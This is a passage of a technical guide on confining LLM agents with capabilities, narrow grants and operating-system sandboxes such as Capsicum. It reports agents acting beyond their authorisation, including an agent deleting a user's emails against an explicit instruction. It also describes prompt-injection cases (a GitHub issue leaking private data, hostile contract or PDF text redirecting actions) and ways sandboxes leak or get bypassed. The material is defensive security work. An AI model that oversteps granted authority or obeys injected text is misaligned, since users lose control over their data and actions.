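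A single server can also pool authority if the user's account covers many things, as in the GitHub case from the first section. Invariant Labs demonstrated that attack on repositories it had set up (*GitHub MCP Exploited*, 2025). It planted the malicious issue in a public repository, then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The agent's pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow".

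The person who wrote the issue chose which repositories to read, the call used the user's authority, and the only check was whether the user's account could access them. Invariant Labs therefore doesn't consider this a bug in GitHub's server. It proposes a rule, which its own product can enforce, that limits each session to one repository. The rule stops this attack but also prevents legitimate work across two repositories.

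In December 2025, GitHub announced a "lockdown mode" that filters what the agent reads (GitHub, 2025). In public repositories, it hides from the agent anything written by people without permission to change the code. Fewer people can then plant instructions, but the agent's authority is as broad as before.

The filter later had a confused deputy flaw itself. According to the vulnerability record *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (Positive Technologies, 2026), a server shared by several users ran everyone's lockdown checks with the credentials of whoever had connected first. Later users' requests were therefore checked with the first user's authority, which could give the wrong answer about which content was safe.

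### Whether capabilities remove the problem

Semgrep's essay says an object-capability system has "No confused deputies." This is true of Hardy's compiler, because the user's request includes the reference to the output file, and users can pass only references they hold. But an agent can be a confused deputy, because it often receives several references at the start and chooses among them after reading hostile text.

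Suppose the contracts agent must also send a short question to an outside lawyer, so it holds two mail capabilities, m1 for Dana and m2 for the lawyer. One contract contains an instruction to send the full summary to the lawyer. If the model complies, it sends the summary to the wrong person using m2, a genuine capability that it received for this task.

Capability researchers accept that confused deputy attacks can still happen in capability systems. In the mailing-list thread *Confused deputy*, Karp (2026) asked whether anyone had proved that such systems rule out the attack. William Leslie replied that a program can still put its capabilities in a table and let the client choose one. Mark Miller, who has written about capabilities for decades, answered that a program is safe if it uses only capabilities to designate things. He said many normal programs don't meet that strict condition,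 but most of them still aren't vulnerable. That is less reassuring for agents, because a programmer normally decides which reference each line of code uses, whereas a language model decides again at every step. An agent with a list of handles closely resembles Leslie's program, because hostile text can influence which handle the agent uses, much as the client chooses from the table.

The most detailed criticism is by Rajani, Garg and Rezk in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016). They define a program as free of confused deputy attacks if, for every object the attacker wants to change, either the attacker can't influence its final value or the attacker could have written that value directly. They prove that capabilities stop the compiler attack, in which the attacker supplies the reference. But capabilities don't help when the program already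 holds the reference and the attacker influences what it writes, as when text typed into a website corrupts a database. Capabilities guarantee safety under this definition only if trusted code never holds a reference to anything the attacker wants to change, which Rajani and colleagues admit would rule out almost every useful program.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Under Rajani and colleagues' definition, even the minimal grant leaves the agent a confused deputy, because suppliers influence a message that they couldn't send in the user's name. The user wants that influence, and Rajani and colleagues' model lets a programmer exempt such steps. Karp's narrower definition requires somebody else to designate the resource. Suppliers who influence only the wording of the summary then don't make the agent a confused deputy, but the line about the lawyer does, because it designates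 m2. Both definitions therefore cover an agent that picks the wrong reference.

Rajani and colleagues instead track who has influenced each value and stop attacker-influenced values from reaching protected objects. In their small programming language this prevents every such attack, though it makes programs slower. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (Gallo, 2026) proposes a related rule for authority. A step that depends on several sources keeps only the authority that all of them share, unless someone explicitly authorises a combination. Under this rule, even the message to Dana would need explicit authorisation, because it depends on suppliers who aren't allowed to use the user's mailbox. Gallo's proof also assumes a complete record of what caused what. Any text a language model has read may affect its later output, so a record that included every possible influence would soon list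 every source for every call.

Dividing references among several agents is easier, and there is some evidence that it works. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, tested a team of coding agents in which one runs the tests, another edits the code, and so on. Each setting had 75 runs:

| What the agents could do | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs completed |
|---|---|---|
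| Everything | 47 | 72 |
| Everything except familiar hazards | 46 | 70 |
| Whatever the whole task needed | 33 | 68 |
| Only what each agent's part needed | 3 | 68 |

Limiting the team's permissions to what the task needed still left 33 successful attacks. All the agents shared those permissions, so even an agent that only had to run the tests could edit the code. Giving each agent its own permissions stopped all but three attacks. In those three, the agent's own permissions allowed the attack, either because they were too broad or because hostile text had influenced the request for them. Separate permissions also raised the average running time from 194 to 316 seconds. The experiment used only one model and five small repairs. Bouras and colleagues' system checks file names against a table, so it is not an object-capability system, but the benefit of separating permissions should carry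 over to one.

### How to test the result

The most direct test is to replace the model with a script, as in the payout example. For each argument that selects an object or destination, the script should try values that the user's account can access but the task doesn't need, such as a fourth contract or the address of Dana's assistant. All of these calls should fail.

The script should then swap references that the agent legitimately holds, such as m1 and m2. Capability checks alone won't block these calls. If a swap could do harm, the developer should give the two references to different agents or have trusted software choose between them.

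In another test, based on Rajani and colleagues' definition, the tester runs the same task with contracts that differ only in their hostile text, then compares what the agent did. The wording of the summary may change, but the agent should use the same files and send to the same recipients. Each version needs several runs because a model's output varies, and a passing result applies only to the texts tried. The tester needs to repeat both tests whenever someone connects a new tool or widens an existing tool's access.

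## Turning a user's request into narrow grants

A person or a program has to decide to give the contracts agent these three files and Dana's address. In the oldest capability designs, the user makes this kind of decision through something they do anyway, such as picking a file. An agent's user writes a sentence instead, and a person or a program has to translate it into capabilities.

### When choosing a file grants access to it

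CapDesk, an experimental desktop built on capabilities, had a trusted file chooser called the powerbox. It could reach every file, but it gave an application only the one the user picked.

Polaris, a Hewlett-Packard Labs project of the mid-2000s, applied this approach to ordinary Windows XP programs. When the user double-clicked a spreadsheet, Polaris copied it to a folder that a restricted account could use, started Excel in that account, and synchronized the copy with the original. If the user then clicked File Open, Polaris replaced Excel's dialog with the powerbox's. One executive used Polaris for several days before learning that anything had changed.

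Programs also need things that no user picks, such as fonts and their own program files. Polaris gave each application a fixed "installation endowment" for these. Coding agents have the same need. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Argus, which checks an agent's operations from inside the operating system. Argus's operators list the package registries and cache folders that an agent may use without the user naming them.

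Ka-Ping Yee, who worked on Polaris, called the approach "security by designation" and contrasted it with "security by admonition", in which the system warns the user and asks for consent. Photo pickers on iPhones and Android phones now work by designation. An app that opens the system's picker receives the photos the user selects and needs no permission for the rest of the library.

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the idea from files to cameras, location and other resources. An app embeds a button that belongs to trusted system software, and a real click on the button grants the app access. The button works only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an app can't reveal it or move it into place just as the user clicks. The action also determines how long access lasts, so a shutter button grants one picture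 and a record button grants video until the user stops recording.

Roesner and colleagues found 143 uses of such resources in 100 popular Android apps. Of these uses, 62% needed only one-time or session access in direct response to a user's action, and only five apps needed permanent access. A malicious app could still trick people into granting access, for example by using location buttons as the squares in a game of tic-tac-toe.

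### Why a sentence designates less than a click

A click in a file chooser identifies one file, and trusted software observes both the click and the file. "The three supplier contracts in this folder" is only a description, so something has to work out which files match it. If the folder holds five documents, finding the contracts may require opening them, which lets a hostile document influence the choice before any grant exists. A name such as "Dana" may match two people in the address book. Verbs can also be ambiguous. "Open" requests one operation, but "sort out the contracts" could mean renaming, moving or deleting them.

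A spoken phrase can work as a grant if the system fixes its meaning beforehand. In Roesner and colleagues' design, the command "Take a picture" grants permission to take one photograph. The camera software has registered that exact phrase, so nobody has to interpret it. But people use agents so that they don't have to learn such phrases.

A request can also contain text that the user didn't write. Argus accepts text as the user's intent only if it arrives through a channel such as the user's terminal. This excludes the documents the agent reads, but a hostile paragraph that the user pastes into the terminal would still be treated as the user's intent.

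### Limits that exist only in prose

Many agents hold broad credentials, and only the wording of the user's request limits them to the task. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this limit holds, using 286 tasks built from 44 documented incidents. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. The test environment deliberately lets the agent post on the forum too, which the user hasn't authorised.

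Four models ran the tasks in three agent frameworks at two levels of reasoning effort, for 6,864 runs. In 19.2% of the runs, the agent did something its user had not authorised. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations, and more reasoning barely changed it (19.1% at high effort, 19.3% at low). In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request or a tedious approved procedure (23.5% of runs), than under malicious injections (17.6%).

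Zhang and colleagues chose situations known to tempt agents, so 19.2% is not the rate to expect in everyday work. They also avoided warning the agent against the forbidden action, so the study mostly tests limits that a request implies, which can be hard to determine. When one user asked an AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, the AI agent also included the venue, city and ticket tier. A human judge considered this outside the request, but a model judge did not.

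Explicit limits can fail too. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway, apparently because the instruction was lost when the software condensed a large inbox to fit the model's context. A read-only capability for the mailbox would have prevented the deletions even if the instruction was lost, just as one for the forum would have prevented the post.

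In Zhang and colleagues' study, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This doesn't show that asking caused the restraint. It is also weak evidence of how approval prompts work in practice, because the simulated user had instructions to refuse every unauthorised action, while real users approve most prompts they see.

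### Who writes the grant

Structured selection is the closest equivalent to a powerbox. The user attaches the three contracts, picks Dana from the address book, and then only has to type what to do with the designated objects. This takes a few clicks and works only if the user knows which objects the task needs.

A developer can instead write a template for each kind of task, which suits repeated work such as paying invoices. *AGENTCAP* (2026) uses policies of this kind. For each capability, the developer lists the acceptable purposes, the trust level the agent needs, and any capabilities it must already hold. When the agent proposes a call, a policy engine checks these conditions and issues a short-lived signed token if all are met.

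The engine also checks where protected arguments came from. It can accept a recipient who appears in the user's instruction and reject one who appears only in a document. But if the user writes "send it to Dana, not to Lee", both names are in the instruction, so the origin check alone would accept either.

A language model can write the grant for each new request, which is more flexible but less predictable. Bouras and colleagues have a model predict what the whole task will need before it sees any repository text or tool output, and trusted software turns that prediction into an upper limit on the agent's permissions. Because the prediction comes first, hostile text can't raise the limit, but the model may still set it too high or too low.

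The last option is to have the agent write a plan for the user to approve once. In Anthropic's data, users rejected plans far more often than single actions, so they may read plans more carefully. A plan limits the agent only if software blocks every action outside it, and the agent can't list steps that depend on what it hasn't read yet.

### IntentCap: one source for each field

In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) combine structured selection with a model's draft. Their system, IntentCap, divides everything an agent reads into four sources, and each field of a capability may take its value from only one of them:

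- The user's request supplies the goal, the selected objects, the permitted destinations and any approvals.
- Workflow instructions, such as a manual or a system policy, supply the procedure.
- Tool definitions supply the form of each call and the credentials it can use.
- The runtime environment, which includes documents and tool results, supplies observed values.

In the paper's example, a user selects two PDFs and asks the agent to extract the tables, save them as spreadsheets, and create one GitHub issue in the org/proj repository.

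1. Trusted software labels each input by where it came from. It takes the user's maximum authority from the structured parts of the request: the two files, the repository and the permission to create an issue.
2. A language model drafts a "lease", a short-lived capability to create the issue. It copies "org/proj" into the repository field and points to the place in the request where it found the name. The text of the issue may draw on the PDFs.
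3. A checker, which is ordinary program code, confirms that the pointer is right and that the lease allows nothing beyond the user's authority.
4. The agent creates the issue, and the lease expires.

Suppose a PDF contains hidden instructions to use attacker/repo. The model may draft a lease for that repository, but the checker rejects it because the name doesn't appear in the user's request. The same rule catches mistakes, as when the software misreads a table header as the repository's name. Leases can only narrow what the user authorised, and an agent that passes work to another can hand over only part of its own lease.

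Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, including AgentDojo, and the checker accepted no unsafe ones. It also covered all 3,813 reference actions for legitimate work in a test modelled on one of those benchmarks. To test whether separating the sources mattered, they merged all four into one trusted source. The checker then wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%.

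A replay shows how the checker handles recorded events, but not whether a working agent would finish its tasks or whether an attacker who knows the design could get around it. Zheng and colleagues leave three topics for later work: attack success in complete runs, the delay that enforcement adds, and attacks on the labelling and drafting steps.

The guarantee also depends on the first step. If the user types a sentence without selecting anything, trusted software has to extract the destination from that sentence, and the checker will enforce any mistake it makes. Some legitimate requests also don't fit the ownership rule. For example, a user might want the issue created in whichever repository the PDF names. IntentCap allows this only if the user has explicitly authorised choosing the repository that way.

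### Progent and MiniScope

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model write rules about tools and their arguments. For the contracts task, one rule might allow "send email" only if the recipient is Dana. Ordinary code checks every call against the rules and blocks anything they don't allow. The model writes the first set from the user's request alone, then proposes changes as the agent learns more.

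When the model proposes a new policy, Progent applies it automatically if it allows only tool calls that the current policy already allows. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Progent compares the two policies with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. Changing the allowed recipient from "anyone at the company" to "Dana" is a narrowing, but changing it from "Dana" to "Lee" is an expansion, even though both policies allow one recipient.

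*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argued that, in an earlier version, hostile text in a tool result could lead the model to loosen the rules. In the current version, the model can still propose looser rules, but they no longer take effect unnoticed.

On AgentDojo, the first policy alone cut attack success from 39.9% to 2.5%. However, Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive read-only tools in every task, so the result provides little evidence about limiting what an agent reads.

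*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) builds grants from the named permissions, or scopes, that services such as Gmail already attach to the access tokens they issue. Each scope allows a set of operations. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope finds the set of scopes that covers every planned operation with the lowest total weight, where a scope's weight is the number of operations it allows. The user approves the result, and trusted software holds the real credentials and checks each call.

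The calculation is worth doing because services' permissions overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to choose the scopes, commercial models found the least-privileged set 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. Developers make similar mistakes. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have sufficed, and the extra operations included changing and deleting mail.

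The "cheapest" scope isn't always the safest, because a scope that allows one destructive operation counts as cheaper than one that allows ten harmless ones. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best set is unique. Two sets may each be enough for the task without either containing the other, and someone then has to judge which would do less damage.

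MiniScope also leaves arguments unrestricted because its creators feared that asking about each recipient or file would overwhelm users. Its permission to send mail therefore covers any address.

In the contracts task, the minimal grant permits five effects in total. An agent that can read, overwrite and delete 12,000 files has 36,000 possible effects on existing files alone, and it can also create files, send emails and do whatever else the shell allows.

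| Form of grant | Files it can read | Files it can change or delete | New files | Email recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's full account | 12,000 | 12,000 | Any number | Anyone |
| Separate scopes for reading, creating and sending | 12,000 | 0 | Any number | Anyone |
| Limits on arguments, with reading left open | 12,000 | 0 | One | Dana, repeatedly |
| Minimal grant | 3 | 0 | One | Dana, once |

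The second row is roughly what MiniScope would achieve if the services offered such scopes, and the third is close to Progent as Shi and colleagues set it up for AgentDojo. A stricter Progent policy could also limit reading to the three contracts. Counting effects treats them all as equally harmful, so it can't rank every pair of grants. In this table, though, each row allows strictly less than the one above it.

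### When the grant is too small

If a contract's prices are in an annex in another folder, a grant to read the contract doesn't cover the annex. Polaris had the same difficulty with linked spreadsheets, since opening one didn't designate the others. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that users can't specify every permission in advance, because new subgoals appear during the work.

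If the software just refuses, the agent may produce a summary without the prices. By default, Progent returns an error with the reason and an instruction to try other tools or arguments. This lets the agent continue the task but could hide from the user that something is missing. The agent should at least tell the user what it couldn't open.

A powerbox is a better way to request access than a consent prompt. The agent requests "the price annex", trusted software opens a file chooser, and the user picks the file. Finding the right file probably takes more thought than clicking "Allow". But hostile text could influence the wording of the request, so the chooser should label the request as the agent's and show what the agent could do with the file.

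Frequent confirmation prompts would bring back the fatigue capabilities are meant to remove. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm something for 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Choosing "Always allow" ended the prompts for a permission by making it available in every later session. A user who does this often enough recreates the broad standing authority the system was supposed to replace.

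Progent needed approval for only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo. Stricter grants would probably need it more often, because the agents in this test could already use most reading tools and rarely had to ask for more. Shi and colleagues also compared ways of answering the requests. Approving every expansion left attack success at 1.0%. Denying every expansion lowered it further but reduced utility somewhat. Human review brought it to zero, but the reviewer removed every inappropriate rule, which most users would not do in routine work.

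An agent's request for more authority is weak evidence that it needs more. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 models on 544 scenarios, in which 6 models chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. The paper argues that an agent's authority should be able to change during a task, but that more consequential changes should be harder to make.

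A company can decide most cases beforehand. The original grant could include reading another file in the same project, and no summarising task should get permission to change a payout account. That leaves a person to decide about actions that are hard to undo or that involve a new recipient, a payment or a public post, especially when the request comes after the agent reads outside material.

The decision also depends on which capabilities the agent already holds. Letting the contracts agent read the annex is fairly safe while it can write only to Dana, but less so if it can also write to the lawyer. For code, it is harder to decide what to grant. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) says that a request to fix a failing test shouldn't give the agent write access to the system that builds and releases the software. But it notes that project documents often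 contain real commands, so an instruction the agent finds in a file may be exactly what the task requires.

### How to test the derivation

The tester can reuse the contracts that differ only in their hostile text, this time to compare the grants made before the agent starts work. These should be identical. If they differ, some part of the system derived a grant from text the user didn't write. Later expansions of the grants may differ, but each should have a recorded approval or a rule that permitted it.

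The tester should also compare grants with what agents actually use. If the contracts agent regularly receives 40 files and opens three, the grant is too broad. Unused authority isn't always a mistake, since a task may need a file only in some cases. A grant that the agent uses in full may also include something the user never intended. Two people should therefore write grants independently for a sample of requests. Where they disagree, the request was ambiguous, and the software should have asked the user before granting anything.

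*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring false denials and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. For each task, the tester can record the legitimate calls that failed, the requests for more authority, and how many of those requests the user approved. If the user approved nearly all of them, the grants may be too narrow, or the user may have stopped reading the requests. The tester can find out which by planting a few unjustified requests and checking whether the user approves them.

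## Confining the agent's process: operating-system sandboxes and Capsicum

A narrow grant does little to limit an agent that also has an unrestricted shell. The operating system has to enforce the limits, since programs go through it to open files and network connections. Coding agents usually rely on a sandbox, a set of restrictions on a process and every program it starts. Capsicum, a capability system built into the Unix-like operating system FreeBSD, instead gives each process references to particular files and connections.

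### What coding agents use today

Claude Code and Codex rely on restrictions that each operating system already offers. On macOS they use Seatbelt, which checks a process's actions against a written policy, such as a list of folders it may write to. On Linux they use bubblewrap, which gives a program its own view of the machine, with some folders read-only or missing and the network disconnected. Codex adds seccomp, which filters system calls (the requests a program makes to the kernel). Claude Code has an optional seccomp filter that blocks sockets between programs on the same machine. Codex can also fall back on Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process give up access to parts of the file system.

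A container also gives programs their own files and network, and can enclose the whole agent instead of single commands. Containers share the host's kernel, but a virtual machine has its own, so Anthropic describes virtual machines as the strongest separation.

The two products have different defaults on a user's own machine, according to Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. For Claude Code, every row after the first applies once the user turns on the sandbox.

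| | Claude Code, October 2026 | Codex, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| Commands can read | Nearly the whole computer | Most files, unless the user adds rules |
| Commands can write | Working folder, temporary folder | Working folder, temporary folders |
| Network | Each new host needs approval | Off, and use needs approval |
| Outside the sandbox | File and web tools, MCP servers, hooks | MCP servers, app connectors, browser tools |

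Hooks are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points. Both products keep their own settings files read-only, even inside the working folder, so that a command can't edit them to give the agent more access next time.

Codex runs most commands inside the sandbox without asking, and Claude Code has a mode that does the same. OpenAI's *Sandbox* presents this as a remedy for approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, but doesn't explain how Anthropic measured this. The remaining prompts are more likely to matter, because many of them concern leaving the sandbox. The figure doesn't show whether users read those prompts more carefully or how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

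### One program under two kinds of limit

Suppose the contracts agent uses a small program that reads one contract and writes its prices to a file. The agent runs it once for each supplier. With a path allow-list, one policy covers the whole session:

```
Policy:
    read   /work/contracts/*
    write  /work/prices/*

Program:
    in  = open("/work/contracts/acme.txt", reading)
    out = open("/work/prices/acme.txt", writing)
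    extract_prices(in, out)
```

Under Capsicum, the program gives up its other access before it looks at the supplier's text (the code is simplified and omits error checks):

```
    in  = open("/work/contracts/acme.txt", reading)
    out = open("/work/prices/acme.txt", writing)
    cap_rights_limit(in, CAP_READ)
    cap_rights_limit(out, CAP_WRITE)
    cap_enter()
    extract_prices(in, out)
```

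If a flaw in `extract_prices` lets a malicious contract take over the program, the allow-list still permits the program to read the other two contracts and overwrite their price files. Under Capsicum, the program can read only Acme's contract and write only Acme's prices.

The sandbox sets one boundary and leaves authority ambient inside it, so every program the agent starts can use every permitted path and host. With Capsicum, each process holds its own references and can pass them to other processes. A developer could write a separate path policy for each run, but would then have to describe the program's needs in both the code and the policy and keep the two consistent.

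Path lists also had a more basic weakness in several tools from around 2000, which compared the file name in each system call with a list and then let the kernel open the file. Anderson (2017) explains in *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques* that these tools failed because "a path is a list of instructions, not a name". The path can lead to a different file by the time the kernel follows it. A seccomp filter that checks file names has the same problem. Seatbelt and bubblewrap don't, because they don't depend on a separate check of the name before the kernel looks up the file. The objection to them is that everything inside the boundary shares the same authority.

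### Capsicum step by step

*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) builds capabilities out of file descriptors, the numbers a Unix program uses to refer to its open files and connections. The kernel keeps the list of what each number refers to, so a program can't gain access by making up a number, just as the contracts agent gains nothing by writing "c7".

1. The process opens what it needs while it still has the user's ordinary authority.
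2. It removes rights from each descriptor. This step matters because an ordinary descriptor allows more than people expect. Even one opened only for reading lets a program change the file's permissions. The 2010 design had about 60 separate rights, and a process could remove rights but not add them. (That design wrapped a descriptor in a second object. FreeBSD's *cap_enter.2* records the later change to `cap_rights_limit`, which limits the descriptor itself.)
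3. It calls `cap_enter`, which puts it in capability mode. It can't leave this mode, and every process it starts is in the mode too. The kernel now refuses access through global names, including file paths, process numbers and network addresses.
4. If it holds a descriptor for a folder, it can still open files below that folder. With a descriptor for `/lib`, the name `libc.so.7` works, but `../etc/passwd` and `/etc/passwd` don't. The kernel applies this rule during the lookup itself, which leaves no gap between check and use.
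5. It can receive further descriptors over a local socket from a process that holds them. They arrive with whatever rights the sender left on them.

The last step is enough to build a powerbox. Once the user picks the price annex, a trusted program outside the sandbox opens it and sends the agent's process a read-only descriptor. Nobody has to add the annex's folder to a policy that other programs share.

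The work needed to adapt a program varies. Watson and colleagues put the main loop of tcpdump, which displays network traffic, into capability mode with a two-line change. But the program could still read the user's keystrokes through its terminal, so they removed that right too. Host name lookups also failed, because a system library didn't open its settings file until it was first needed, and by then the process could no longer open files by path. Adapting the file compressor gzip took 409 more lines of code, an increase of about 16%.

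Sandboxing the Chromium browser with Capsicum took about 100 lines of code, compared with 11,301 for a sandbox based on seccomp's original, very restrictive form and 22,350 for the Windows sandbox. These counts measure programming effort, not how secure each sandbox is. Chromium's developers had already split the browser into separate processes, so the 100 lines don't include that work.

Agents are harder to confine because they run compilers, package managers and other unadapted programs that expect to open files by path. Watson and colleagues discuss Plash, a shell that keeps the user's authority and starts each program in its own sandbox. This approach would suit an agent, but they had only begun to explore it on Capsicum, and some programs do more than read one stream and write another. Claude Code's and Codex's sandboxes also don't support FreeBSD. On Linux, a developer can imitate part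 of the method by opening files outside a sandbox and passing in the descriptors. Linux's own "capabilities", which appear in many container settings, are different because they divide up the administrator's privileges and don't designate particular objects.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies the idea in software above the operating system. Each agent process has its own capabilities, and a child process can receive only the same authority or less. Loading a new skill or tool changes what the model can attempt, but not its authority. In the project's own evaluation, Zhang reports no unauthorised effects and no false denials out of 119. Zhang doesn't claim to provide a kernel-level sandbox, and a local MCP server still runs with the host account's access, so a deployer would need an operating-system boundary underneath.

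### The confinement problem and the constructor check

A program with access to only some files may still be able to leak what it reads. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, defined confinement as running a program so that it can't transmit information to any program except its caller. For example, a summariser borrowed from a stranger should return the summary to the user without sending the contracts to its author. Capability designers use the term more broadly, to cover what the program can damage as well as what it can leak. They also allow the caller to authorise other recipients, such as Dana.

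Two capability operating systems, KeyKOS and its successor EROS, could check most of this before a program started. KeyKOS used a trusted object called a factory, which EROS called a constructor:

1. The summariser's author gives the constructor the code and every capability that each new copy will start with, then seals it so that nobody can add more.
2. The constructor examines the capabilities. It accepts one that allows only reading, provided that anything obtained through it is read-only too. Without that condition, a program could read a folder and find a reference to a writable file inside. It also accepts a capability to another constructor whose programs are confined. Anything else, such as a network connection, counts as a hole.
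3. The user asks whether the program is confined. The constructor answers yes if it found no holes, or only holes the user has authorised.
4. The user requests a new copy and supplies its memory, the contracts and a place for the summary. The copy starts with these and with the capabilities already checked.

The constructor checks only what the code can reach, without analysing the code itself, which the author can keep secret. The check doesn't cover covert channels, which Lampson also discussed, such as a program signalling through the load it puts on the machine.

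A similar check would help someone deciding whether to install an MCP server that reads private files. Today such a server typically runs with all the permissions of the user's account, including network access, so it would fail the check. A server that needs one outside service would have one hole, which the user could consider before giving it any files.

### How sandboxes fail in practice

If a developer permits github.com so that the agent can download a library, a hijacked agent may be able to upload private code to an attacker's repository there. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains creates this risk, because its proxy checks the host's name and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default. OpenAI's *Permissions* also notes that a domain rule doesn't make the destination trustworthy.

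In Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code, the sandbox holds a limited GitHub credential. A proxy outside the sandbox checks details such as whether the agent is pushing to the configured branch before attaching the real access token. The limited credential works much like a capability, because it covers certain operations on a particular branch instead of everything at github.com.

**Secrets may be inside the sandbox.** Project folders often contain `.env` files with passwords and access keys. Claude Code's sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so users have to list them. Codex users can block all `.env` files with one rule, but on Linux and Windows Codex may search for them only to a set depth before the sandbox starts, so the rule can miss files in deeper folders.

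Hiding a key also stops legitimate programs from using it. Claude Code can instead give commands a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key in requests to chosen hosts. The commands can't copy the real key, but they can still use it at those hosts. Credentials also reach programs through environment variables, which child processes inherit. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* therefore starts Claude Code through a wrapper that removes credentials from the environment.

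**Helper programs may run outside the sandbox.** A rule that stops Claude Code's shell commands from reading a file doesn't stop its built-in Read tool, and the list of allowed domains doesn't limit its web-fetching tool. Local MCP servers and hooks run with the user's full access. In the contracts task, the message to Dana would probably go through an MCP server, so the shell's sandbox wouldn't limit who it could be sent to. A sandboxed command that can access the local socket controlling Docker, a popular container system, effectively has control of the whole machine.

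Running the entire agent in a container or virtual machine also confines its tools and local servers. But a build script that the agent edits may later run on a developer's own machine, with that developer's authority.

**People loosen the sandbox settings.** In its account of auto mode, Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new ability needs configuration and some tools don't work inside the sandbox. Anthropic suggests excluding Docker commands from the sandbox, but a broad exclusion covers everything Docker can do. A rule that lets Claude Code run a command without asking also lets it retry that command outside the sandbox without asking. If a package that the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default.

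Companies can prevent much of this centrally. Claude Code has settings that disable the retry and stop the program from starting without a sandbox. In its own deployment, OpenAI restricts Codex to sandboxed modes and requires approval for unfamiliar network destinations.

Flaws in the sandbox software or the kernel can let a process escape, so deployers need to install updates and keep the most valuable credentials on another machine.

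### Whether a sandbox is enough for coding

There is a good case for using only a sandbox in ordinary coding. A build may touch thousands of files, and neither the user nor a model can list them all beforehand. Existing tools run unchanged in a sandbox, version control can undo most bad edits, and the sandbox's limits apply to whatever the model runs. If an agent works on a copy of a public project in a disposable container, with no credentials and no network, per-file capabilities would add little. The main remaining risk is the code the agent writes, which someone will run outside the container.

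The case weakens when the agent has private data and a way to send it out. Anthropic warns that any approach allowing outgoing connections can leak whatever the agent can read. Coding work often needs both private data and outgoing connections, for example to install packages while working on a company's private code. A boundary that fits the whole job exactly can also be too wide for the individual agents inside it. In the coding experiment by Bouras and colleagues, limits set for the whole task stopped far fewer attacks than separate limits for each agent. That system was not an operating-system sandbox, but agents that share one sandbox share its authority in the same way.

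Sandboxes have the most difficulty with remote services. A sandbox can allow or block a connection to a mail service, but it normally can't detect who a message is addressed to. Deploying software or changing an issue tracker raises the same problem. For these actions, a gateway has to hold the real credentials and give the agent narrower references. The sandbox is still necessary, because without it a shell command could find the credentials and bypass the gateway.

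### How to test the boundary

A blocked action alone is weak evidence that a restriction works, because the action may have failed for another reason, such as a mistyped path. Each test therefore needs a positive control, a permitted action that should succeed, and a negative control, a forbidden action that should fail. The tester should also try the forbidden action without the restriction to confirm that it succeeds. Tests should use only dummy secrets, and servers and accounts that the tester owns.

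| What is tested | Positive control: should succeed | Negative control: should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Create a file in the project folder | Create a file in the home folder |
| Reading | Read an ordinary project file | Read a dummy key in the home folder, and another in a project `.env` file |
| Network | Fetch a page from an allowed server | Fetch a page from a server not on the list |
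| Uploads | Download from the approved repository | Upload a dummy secret to another repository on the same host |
| Helper programs | Read a project file through each file tool and MCP server | Read the dummy keys through each of them |
| Startup | Start the agent with the sandbox software installed | Start it on a test machine without that software |
| Capsicum | Read from a descriptor with only the right to read | Write to that descriptor, or open another file by its path |

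Claude Code's default settings fail the reading test even with the sandbox on. An agent that can use all of github.com will probably fail the upload test if the sandbox or its tools contain a credential that works for both repositories.

The agent has to run the test commands itself. Anthropic notes that commands a person types at Claude Code's shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so they don't test it. If the agent offers to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, the tester should decline. Codex has a command that runs any chosen program in its sandbox, which makes the shell tests easy to repeat without the model.

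On FreeBSD, the tester can also inspect authority directly by using `procstat` to list a process's descriptors and the rights on each, then comparing the list with the grant. Any extra descriptor needs an explanation even if every negative control failed as it should, because those controls cover only the access someone thought to test, and nobody would have thought to test whether tcpdump could read keystrokes.

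## Passing capabilities to code that the agent writes

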